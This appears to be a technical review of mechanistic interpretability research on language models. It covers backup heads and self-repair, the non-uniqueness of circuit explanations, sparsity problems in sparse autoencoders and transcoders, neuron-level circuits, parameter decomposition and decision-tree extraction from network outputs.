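Researchers first noticed redundancy in language models when ablations did less damage than expected. In 2022, Wang and colleagues reported backup heads in the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 small, which compensate when other heads are ablated. The next year, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. Callum McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses the token the model is about to predict, so weakening the prediction also weakens the suppression. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda concluded in 2024 that such self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

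In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an ablation's effect self-repair hides in the indirect object circuit. The intact model scored the right name 2.57 above the other name. Ablating the three main name movers reduced this lead only to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. The total loss was then about 0.85, three times the loss from ablating the name movers alone.

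Because a backup looks unimportant while the main heads are running, Gong and colleagues score each head by how much its effect grows once a chosen set S is gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of } u \text{ with } S$$

This score ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The score agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect.

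Single ablations can mislead even more when researchers study connections. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found three connections in GPT-2 small that are enough for the model to complete 86.7% of indirect object sentences correctly when everything else is off. In the full model, cutting any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. It is unclear why a second cut matters so much, because the three connections form a single chain that the first cut already breaks.

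Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines circuits that represent whether something is alive. After removing each circuit, the researchers searched again and found no strong, compact replacement, though they could not rule out one spread over many connections.

The word "repair" suggests that components switch on in response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent repair comes from an opposition that already exists in the intact model. They vary the strength λ of an earlier component's signal from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and find that the contribution of a later component r roughly follows a straight line:

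$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the later component contributes −0.5 in the intact model and +0.5 when the signal is gone, although its rule has not changed. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with negative γ a counterweight. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 components had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their weights point to words for truth or falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

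Gong and colleagues' figures also suggest that the backups were already active, since they contributed 0.57 before any ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also describes a gradual response. Removing ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time increased the backups' contribution and reduced copy suppression towards zero. But the two responses seem to have different causes. Cutting only the direct signal from the removed heads to the later ones was enough to weaken copy suppression, but it hardly affected the backups. One simple rule about direct connections would therefore not explain all self-repair.

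A search for the smallest circuit tends to drop components that counteract others, because including them lowers the score in the intact model. The resulting circuit, like the smaller indirect object circuit that Wang and colleagues decided against, does not respond to damage as the full model does.

### Counting every valid explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network passes the usual tests. They used networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs. Of its possible circuits, 85 gave the right answer every time. The researchers found an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, or more than 45,000 readings altogether.

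This variety arises partly because activations are numbers, not truth values. A neuron that adds two binary inputs produces 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if every value above 0 counts as true, and AND if only 2 does.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

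As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute more gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up, also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit.

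The totals exaggerate the disagreement because Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that worked, not just the minimal ones. A circuit with an idle connection counts separately from the same circuit without it. Still, they report that more than one explanation remained even when they chose only the simplest or sparsest candidates.

Chen and colleagues also found two very different circuits for one task in GPT-2 small, using a search that penalised reusing connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of those in either. Each completed every indirect object sentence correctly with all other connections set to zero. They could differ this much partly because the test required only that the right name be more probable than the other name. With another search method, the lowest overlap between circuits was 6% when they had to choose the right name,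 but 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Distributed computation can also allow different sets of neurons to produce the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three language models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question about the main character often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. The neurons' effects accumulated gradually, and such pairs of subsets were more common when the original answer had a small lead. A sum of weak contributions would produce this pattern, since fewer neurons are needed to overturn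 a small lead.

Circuits with different connections may perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares 75 text-copying circuits found in five Pythia models using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits looked specialised, but each also worked on tokens of the other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports alternative circuits that were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore cannot tell from overlap alone whether two circuits are different mechanisms, and have to test each circuit on the other's inputs.

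### Accepting several explanations or adding criteria

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. They compare this with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the same motions in different terms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that any circuit has several interpretations because researchers can describe it at different levels of abstraction. This variety is harmless, since a detailed description and a coarse one can both be true.

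The pragmatic reply is less convincing when two explanations differ on what happens if a neuron fails, because a researcher who wants to predict the effects of damage has to find out which is right.

Alternatively, Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for the whole state of the network and justify whatever it omits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that restricting the permitted explanations, for example by requiring minimality, can help when the data are too limited to choose between them. If several sufficient mechanisms are present at once, as in overdetermined events, it recommends more targeted interventions.

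When either of two attention heads can do a task without the other, there are two equally small explanations, and minimality gives no reason to prefer one. Ablating the heads separately and together shows that both mechanisms are present, so the single true explanation is that either head is enough. We can still speak of "the" mechanism if we mean the whole arrangement rather than whichever sufficient set of components a search happened to return.

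### Equal accuracy with different circuit sizes

Networks trained for the same task also differ in how many parts they need. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied this with pairs of indirect object sentences with different answers. They ran the model on one sentence but replaced the outputs of a few heads with those from the other. If the model then preferred the other sentence's answer, those heads carried the information that decides it. The researchers looked for the smallest set of heads that switched the model's preference more than 90% of the time. All other heads kept running normally, so these sets are much smaller than the 26-head circuit, and finding them answers a narrower question.

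GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five other models with the same architecture needed two each, though all six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. The five differed from one another only in their random seeds, but GPT-2 small was trained separately, so differences in training might explain its extra head.

Ten training runs of Pythia-160m give a cleaner comparison, because only the seed differed. All ten were 91% to 99% accurate. Two runs needed one head, four needed two heads, three needed three, and the smallest set found in the tenth had five. The size also changed during training. In one run, the smallest set found changed size 12 times from step 20,000 onwards, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

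Some of these changes reflect only small differences in success rate near the 90% threshold. A head that succeeds on 90.1% of pairs is enough alone, while one that succeeds on 89.9% is not. When the true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, estimates from 100 prompts wrongly put it above the threshold 38% of the time. Other differences were large, with the best single head succeeding on 99.4% of pairs in one Pythia run and 23.6% in another.

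Neither accuracy nor the training recipe therefore determines the size of the smallest set. A three-head explanation of one network is not worse than a one-head explanation of another just because it is larger, since the two explain different networks.

### A circuit without a minimal set of heads

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models learn a labelling rule from examples in a prompt. The prompt might label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", then give a new sentence for the model to label. In three models with three to four billion weights, the researchers found the same basic process:

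1. Writer heads in the middle layers add each example sentence's class to the position of its label.
2. Reader heads in later layers compare the new sentence's class with those stored classes, and copy the matching labels.
3. Brake heads suppress the most recent label, which the readers tend to favour.

The main test in Qwen3-4B kept 67 named heads and the late MLPs at the position where the model answers. Every other head at that position received a replacement value, while earlier positions ran normally. With 12 more heads (79 in all), the circuit preserved about 60% of the correct label's lead.

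Gao and Gao later added 110 heads to the 79-head circuit that matter when the labels are meaningful words. For labels such as "foo" and "bar", the intact model's lead was 0.55 in log-probability. The 79-head circuit fell short of this by 0.28, but the 189-head circuit exceeded it by 0.89 because many of the omitted heads reduce the lead. The larger circuit performs better but is less faithful by Wang and colleagues' measure, which counts a gap in either direction.

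Gao and Gao write that their account "departs from a sparse circuit" on minimality. Ablating 20 readers together reduced the lead by 0.74, while ablating any single reader reduced it by at most 0.09. No head added more than 0.2 to the answer directly, so a lead of 1.3 requires at least seven heads. Gao and Gao did not apply Wang and colleagues' criterion, which tests whether each head becomes necessary after others are removed.

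The work is at least partly distributed among the 20 readers, rather than simply duplicated. When the labels were rare words, ablating 17 of the readers reduced the lead by 0.89. Making the remaining three four times as strong recovered only about half of that loss, and making them eight times as strong did more harm. The 17 ablated readers must therefore carry information that the other three lack.

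### The philosophical case against explanation by parts

Philosophers discussed distributed computation long before researchers looked for circuits in language models. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), Paul Smolensky argued that networks compute with units finer than everyday concepts. Descriptions in terms of concepts are therefore only approximate, as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. In his best-known example, he subtracts the activity that represents an empty cup from the activity that represents a cup of coffee. The remainder represents coffee as it is in a cup, including hot brown liquid touching porcelain. The pattern for coffee in a tin would overlap only partly with this one, so no single part of the activity means "coffee" in every context.

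In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon trained a small network to judge whether 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", were true. They trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more. Each network stored all its propositions in the same weights, and adding one proposition changed weights across the network. They argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory works this way, beliefs as people ordinarily understand them do not exist.

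Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording proposed a different kind of explanation in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). A short program can define a network and train it to recognise objects, but the trained weights may have no short description that people can understand. They therefore recommended describing the architecture, the learning rule, the objective and the training data. This explains how the network came to have its abilities, but it can leave out how the network carries them out. In the Pythia runs, the same recipe produced one network that carries an answer in a single head and another that needs at least three heads.

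One reply is that these arguments depend on counting the wrong parts. Andy Clark answered Ramsey, Stich and Garon that patterns of activation can form distinct groups even when no individual unit or weight has a clear meaning. In the example of 100 weak heads, a researcher could likewise describe their combined output as one quantity.

Gao and Gao's writer heads fit this reply. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, but together they write a sentence's class along a single direction. The model never learns some rules from examples, such as whether a word has an even number of letters. When the researchers added the missing class signal by hand, accuracy on such rules rose from 50% to 71%, while adding random directions made almost no difference. The later heads can therefore use this signal, so the direction is more than a convenient summary.

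Dictionary learning searches for such directions automatically. A description that replaces 20 heads with one direction is much shorter and is enough to explain what the later heads read. It does not specify how much each of the 20 heads writes, so predicting the effect of ablating ten of them still requires the longer description.

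## Sparsity in dictionaries of features and in parameter components

A dictionary can describe the combined output of 20 attention heads with a single latent. But researchers train dictionaries to use few latents at a time, and this preference for sparsity affects which latents a dictionary learns.

### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

A sparse autoencoder converts a vector of activations x into a list of latent activations a, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, write the two steps as

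$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, the b terms are constants, and σ sets weak latents to zero. Apart from a term that revives latents that are never active, the loss is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(a)$$

where S(a) penalises activity and λ sets the price. Some designs drop the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the strongest latents.

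Researchers want to keep L0, the number of active latents, small, but L0 changes in jumps, so training has no gradient to follow. They commonly minimize the sum of the latents' activations, known as L1, instead. L0 is itself a substitute for interpretability. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, point out that ratings of how understandable a latent is have no gradient either, and that collecting them during training would often take too long. Counting active latents is quick, and a reader can get through 65 labelled latents more easily than 768 unlabelled numbers.

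Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) note in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that only the reconstruction term of a sparse autoencoder's loss depends directly on the network being studied. Researchers add the sparsity term in the hope that readers will understand the resulting features. Sparsity also does not reliably predict circuit size. An adversarially trained copy of GPT-2 small had fewer active latents than the ordinary copy, but not always a smaller circuit.

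### Splitting and absorption

A large dictionary can lower L0 by replacing a general latent with narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose one latent stands for punctuation and others for what distinguishes commas from full stops, so that each comma needs two latents. If the comma latent also includes the punctuation direction, each comma needs only one, and the dictionary may end up with no latent for punctuation.

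Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B with separate latents for tokens that start with a lowercase l and tokens that start with a capital L. Anyone looking for "starts with L" could easily find both.

Absorption is harder to notice. It can happen when one feature never occurs without another, as the word "short" never occurs without an initial S. The SAE adds the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short" and leaves the general "starts with S" latent off for that word. The general latent still looks like a detector of initial S, even though it misses "short".

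Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features in perpendicular directions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. The researchers then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only with another that was present in 25%. With one latent per feature, this pair needs an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active latents per input. The SAE instead learned one latent that is active when the common feature occurs without the rare one, and another for both together, which takes 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them, and it is lower for the second. An L1 penalty has the same effect. If every latent's direction has length 1, the activations needed to represent both features sum to 2 with separate latents and √2, or about 1.41, with a combined one.

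In Gemma 2 2B, one latent detected tokens that start with S fairly well but did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. The "starts with S" part of the "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as large as the general latent's, but the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much. When the researchers removed just that part, ablating the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

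They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. This is a serious problem for using latents as detectors, because a latent that seems to track deception could stay off in the cases that a narrower latent has taken over.

### Bits per token

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose minimising description length instead of L0. They imagine someone using an SAE to send a network's activations to a friend. As in a two-part code, the sender transmits the dictionary once and then the active latents for each token. With enough tokens, the cost of the dictionary becomes negligible, and the rest is at most about

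$$\text{bits per token} \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

D is the number of latents in the dictionary, so identifying one takes log₂ D bits. B is the number of bits needed to specify how active that latent is, which is 7 here. The table compares three ways of sending activations from GPT-2 small.

| Description | L0 | Dictionary size D | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
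| Raw activations | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible input | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The last row has a latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. L0 is as low as it can be, but identifying the right latent takes 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this case because they multiply 1,999 by 7, where their formula adds 7. With the correct figure, the typical SAE still has the shortest description, but its lead over the extreme dictionary is much smaller than their figure implies. The comparison also favors the SAE, which recovers only 93% of the variance while the other two descriptions are exact. On the other hand, the extreme dictionary has about 10⁶⁰² entries, so the length of describing the dictionary itself is not negligible.

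Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs that reconstructed handwritten digits with equal error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that resembled pen strokes, which many digits share. Latents in sparser SAEs looked more like whole digits from the training set, and those in denser SAEs looked like small fragments.

Description length also gives a rule for when to split. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or it can have three: A alone, B alone, and both together. If a latent is active with probability p, saying whether it is active takes on average

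$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits.

| A and B occur together in | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The third latent always lowers L0, but it makes the description longer when A and B coincide 1% of the time, the rate expected by chance. It starts to shorten the description when they coincide about 2.5% of the time.

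This rule depends on coding each latent separately. A code that exploited the correlation would need 0.680 bits at 8% with either dictionary, because each dictionary's latents determine the other's. Ayonrinde and colleagues code latents separately because they want a reader to be able to understand each latent without knowing which others are active, a property they call independent additivity.

However, coding the latents separately does not prevent absorption. With the frequencies from the artificial example, 25% and 5%, the correct pair of latents takes 1.098 bits and the pair with the gap takes 1.008. The correct pair takes less, 0.992 bits, if the code uses the fact that the rare feature only occurs with the common one, because the sender then reports whether the rare latent is active only when the common one is. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest dictionaries arranged as trees, which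 would allow such a code.

Matryoshka SAEs are also designed to protect general latents. They contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, and the smallest must reconstruct the activations on its own. Martin-Linares and Ling report that this substantially reduces splitting and absorption, but that many latents remain redundant or hard to interpret.

### When L0 is too low

An SAE can learn the wrong latents even if no feature depends on another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from 50 correlated features, with 11 present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. One with an L0 of 18 learned many of them, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

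Mixing improves reconstruction when the limit is too low. With the same limit of 5, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the mixed one. For example, suppose that only one latent may be active, feature A is present at strength 1, and feature B accompanies it 60% of the time at the same strength. A latent that writes only A leaves an average squared error of 0.6. A latent that writes A plus 0.6 of B leaves 0.24, even though B is never present at strength 0.6 in any input.

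Latents also mix negatively correlated features, adding one and subtracting the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a negative component of the Harry Potter feature. Amplifying such a latent to steer a model could push its activations in a direction that corresponds to nothing the model has learned.

They also prove that, below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it even when it starts there. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. At a low L0, this comparison would lead them to choose a wrong dictionary over a perfect one. Raising the L0 limit later in training does not fully correct the errors. An SAE whose limit rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents, while one whose limit fell from 20 to 11 learned the right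 ones.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a test that uses only the dictionary. It averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latent directions d:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \text{average of } |\cos(d_i, d_j)| \text{ over all pairs } i < j$$

Latents that share mixed-in features point in more similar directions, which raises their average similarity. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built from a few latents also worked best at an L0 of around 200, on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs, even those for large models, have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

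The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. In one layer of Gemma the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, so the test is better at ruling out low values than at finding the right one. At an L0 of 750, some latents appeared to be active too often and others too rarely, which suggests that no single setting suits every latent. The best value may also depend on the task. In the earlier study of first letters, also on Gemma 2 2B, the cleanest latents came from SAEs with an L0 between 25 and 100.

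### Transcoders that take a different route

A transcoder is a variant of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input using sparse latents, which makes it much easier to trace how latents affect one another. But a transcoder replaces the layer's computation, so it can produce the right output by a method the layer doesn't use.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each number it receives. With ReLU as the function that turns negative values into zero, it does so by

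$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these two latents for each number. Olah then repeated one input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned a single latent for that whole input, which is sparser than handling it with three general latents.

The original layer does not treat the repeated input specially, so the new latent misdescribes the layer. Such latents formed only when an input was repeated and training included a sparsity penalty. They mostly disappeared when Olah also trained the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Olah calls these results very preliminary, but the example is simple enough to show that a transcoder can be sparse and reconstruct the layer's output well without being mechanistically faithful.

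Cross-layer transcoders make a larger shortcut possible, because their latents can write to every later layer as well as their own. This lets a single latent represent a feature that persists through ten layers, but it also lets the transcoder skip steps in the network's computation. Suppose a network's first layer computes a ⊕ b and c ⊕ d, and its second layer checks whether both are 1. Both are 1 for only four combinations of inputs. The transcoder can have a first-layer latent for each combination, which writes both the intermediate results and the final answer. For those inputs, the transcoder needs no active latents in the second layer, although the real network would fail without its second layer. A penalty on the number of active latents encourages this shortcut, because writing to more layers doesn't increase the penalty.

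*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that in a Boolean network whose true mechanism is known, a cross-layer transcoder replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations. Widely used sparsity penalties encouraged this. In real language models, ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes produced sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. This evidence is weaker because the true mechanism is unknown, so nobody can be sure which account is wrong.

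### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries partly because they believed circuits of neurons would be far too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these circuits need not be so large in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents".

Previous comparisons used the numbers that an MLP adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of neurons inside the MLP and needed about a hundredth as many. They think this is probably because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes single neurons natural units, whereas each output number mixes many neurons.

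The remaining gap closed when they changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. About 200 neurons then reproduced the preference almost perfectly, with the other MLP neurons set to their averages, and ablating those 200 removed it almost entirely. SAE latents gave circuits of similar size. Neurons are also part of the model, so they leave no reconstruction error to explain.

Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

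These experiments undermine the claim that SAEs are necessary for small circuits. They provide less evidence about how readable neurons are, because the 23 neurons were chosen for their clear descriptions and the other 234 remain unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Dividing up the weights

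Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in the weights instead of the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treated all of a network's weights as one long vector and wrote it as a sum of components. Starting from the minimum description length principle, they wanted the components to add up to the original weights, only a few to be used on any input, and each to be simple. Their method recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks but needed too much memory for larger ones, because every component was as large as the whole network.

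Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by dividing each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

A subcomponent measures how far the incoming activations point along v and writes a proportional amount in the direction u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows mechanisms in superposition.

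*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the idea to a complete language model, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). The method has four requirements:

- **Parameter faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's weights.
- **Minimality:** as few components as possible matter on any one input.
- **Mechanistic faithfulness:** every set that includes the components that matter is enough to produce the network's output on that input.
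- **Simplicity:** each component involves as little computation as possible.

A second network estimates the causal importance g of every subcomponent on every input, from 0 to 1, and training pushes these values down. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m, with

$$g \le m \le 1$$

and requires the output to stay the same. A subcomponent with g = 1 has to stay fully on. One with g = 0 may be on, off or anywhere in between.

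### Why minimality needs an adversary

Without the third requirement, minimality has a useless solution. One could invent a component for each training input that gives the right output when all the others are off, then add one more so that they all sum to the original weights. Each input would need only one component, but the components would form a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network. The third requirement excludes this solution because turning on the components for other inputs would ruin the output.

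The requirement also makes components that cancel each other, like v₂ and v₃ in the XOR network, count as important. It lets us combine explanations of different inputs too, because if one set of components explains one input and another set explains a second, the two sets together still work on both.

Training cannot try every combination of masks. Bushnaq and colleagues drew masks at random, which can miss the harmful combinations. Suppose 10,000 subcomponents judged unimportant each move the score of the right answer by 0.01, half of them up and half down. With random masks, most of these effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.3. A mask that keeps only the downward half lowers the score by 50. VPD therefore adds masks that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as it can.

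### Decomposing a small language model

The model in the VPD experiments has four layers and 67 million weights. The researchers divided 24 of its matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and on average 205 mattered at each token.

| Subcomponents running | Loss on new text | Share of the original training compute that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
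| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The small selection for each token therefore performs like a much less trained version of the model. This is still a respectable result for replacing nearly every matrix at once. The researchers mention that when an SAE with 16 million latents replaced the activations of just one layer of GPT-4, the model performed like one trained with 10% of the compute, although figures from different models are hard to compare.

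VPD seems to avoid feature splitting. When the number of available subcomponents varied from half the usual number to four times as many, the number in use, counting those active at least once in a million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders with larger dictionaries used almost all of the extra latents. With the usual training objectives, VPD also damaged the model less than transcoders did at the same sparsity, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained with the same objectives.

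Subcomponents can span several attention heads. Several heads in the model's second layer attend to recent tokens, and one pair of subcomponents accounts for much of that attention. Removing the interaction between the two destroyed the attention to recent tokens in all of those heads. A circuit described in terms of heads would have listed this one mechanism several times.

The decomposition is less robust than the researchers would like, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can still severely disrupt the model's output. The researchers let an adversary search for harmful masks and used KL divergence to measure how far the output probabilities moved from the original. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

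But requiring complete robustness may be too strict. An adversary can exploit noise here just as it can with pruned circuits, and withstanding this might require treating nearly every component as important. The researchers have not settled how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring it for the ablations that people are likely to perform in practice.

The compute needed for a full decomposition is another obstacle. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the parts of a network that a chosen kind of input uses and leave the rest in one large catch-all component. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the code that styles web pages, using about 7% of the compute that decomposing the whole model had taken. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible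 effects on other text.

### The missing measure of simplicity

Simplicity is the hardest of VPD's four requirements to state precisely. It is necessary because without it, the whole network could count as a single component and satisfy the other three.

Restricting subcomponents to rank one excludes this solution, but it still allows unrelated mechanisms to merge. If two mechanisms read from different directions v₁ and v₂ but write in the same direction u, their sum is

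$$u v_1^{\top} + u v_2^{\top} = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^{\top}$$

which also has rank one. If no input uses both mechanisms, merging them does not increase the number of subcomponents that matter on any input, so minimality gives no reason to keep them apart. VPD therefore charges extra for subcomponents that matter on many inputs, which encourages it to separate them.

The researchers regard both the rank limit and the extra penalty as proxies, and do not claim that either is the best choice. They want a short description of the computation, which a short list of the weights involved may not provide. They write that they "lack a principled, general-purpose measure of the computational simplicity" of a subcomponent. Without one, nobody can say whether 205 subcomponents per token explain a model more simply than 65 latents or 200 neurons.

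## Short rules and minimal sufficient reasons

Researchers can also explain a network without looking inside it. They run it on many inputs, record its outputs and search for a short set of rules that gives the same outputs. The length of the rules needed depends on what the network computes and the language the rules are written in, but not on how many components the network has.

### Extracting a tree from a network's answers

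In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented an algorithm called TREPAN that needs only a network's answers. It builds a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of questions until each case reaches a leaf that gives an answer. The steps are:

1. Run the network on the training examples and replace their true labels with the network's answers. The tree starts as a single leaf.
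2. Pick the leaf where another question could do the most good. Its priority is the share of cases that reach it times the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf with 40% of cases and 10% disagreement scores 0.04, ahead of one with 5% of cases and 50% disagreement, which scores 0.025.
3. Collect at least 1,000 examples that reach this leaf. If there are too few, invent more by drawing each feature's value from its distribution in the training data, and let the network label them.
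4. Find the yes-or-no question that best separates the network's answers, then try to improve it by turning it into "are at least m of these n conditions true?"
5. Stop when the network gives nearly all cases at each leaf the same answer, or when the tree has 15 questions.

Inventing examples solves a shortage of data. One dataset had 303 heart patients, so four rounds of even splits would leave only about 19 per branch. But drawing each feature separately can produce patients who could not exist, and the tree then has to match the network's answers on them too.

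Craven and Shavlik measured accuracy, fidelity and size. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the tree classifies correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the network. Size is the number of questions in the tree or the number of conditions in those questions, and they reported both. The table compares extracted trees with trees that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data.

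| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy, learned / extracted | Fidelity of extracted tree | Questions, learned / extracted | Conditions, learned / extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% / 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 | 17.5 / 20.8 |
| Gene promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% / 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 | 11.2 / 23.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% / 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 | 155.0 / 36.0 |
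| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% / 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 | 20.1 / 20.8 |

The extracted trees always have fewer questions, but in three of the four tasks they have more conditions. Because comprehensibility is hard to measure, Craven and Shavlik used size as a proxy and did not test whether people understood the trees.

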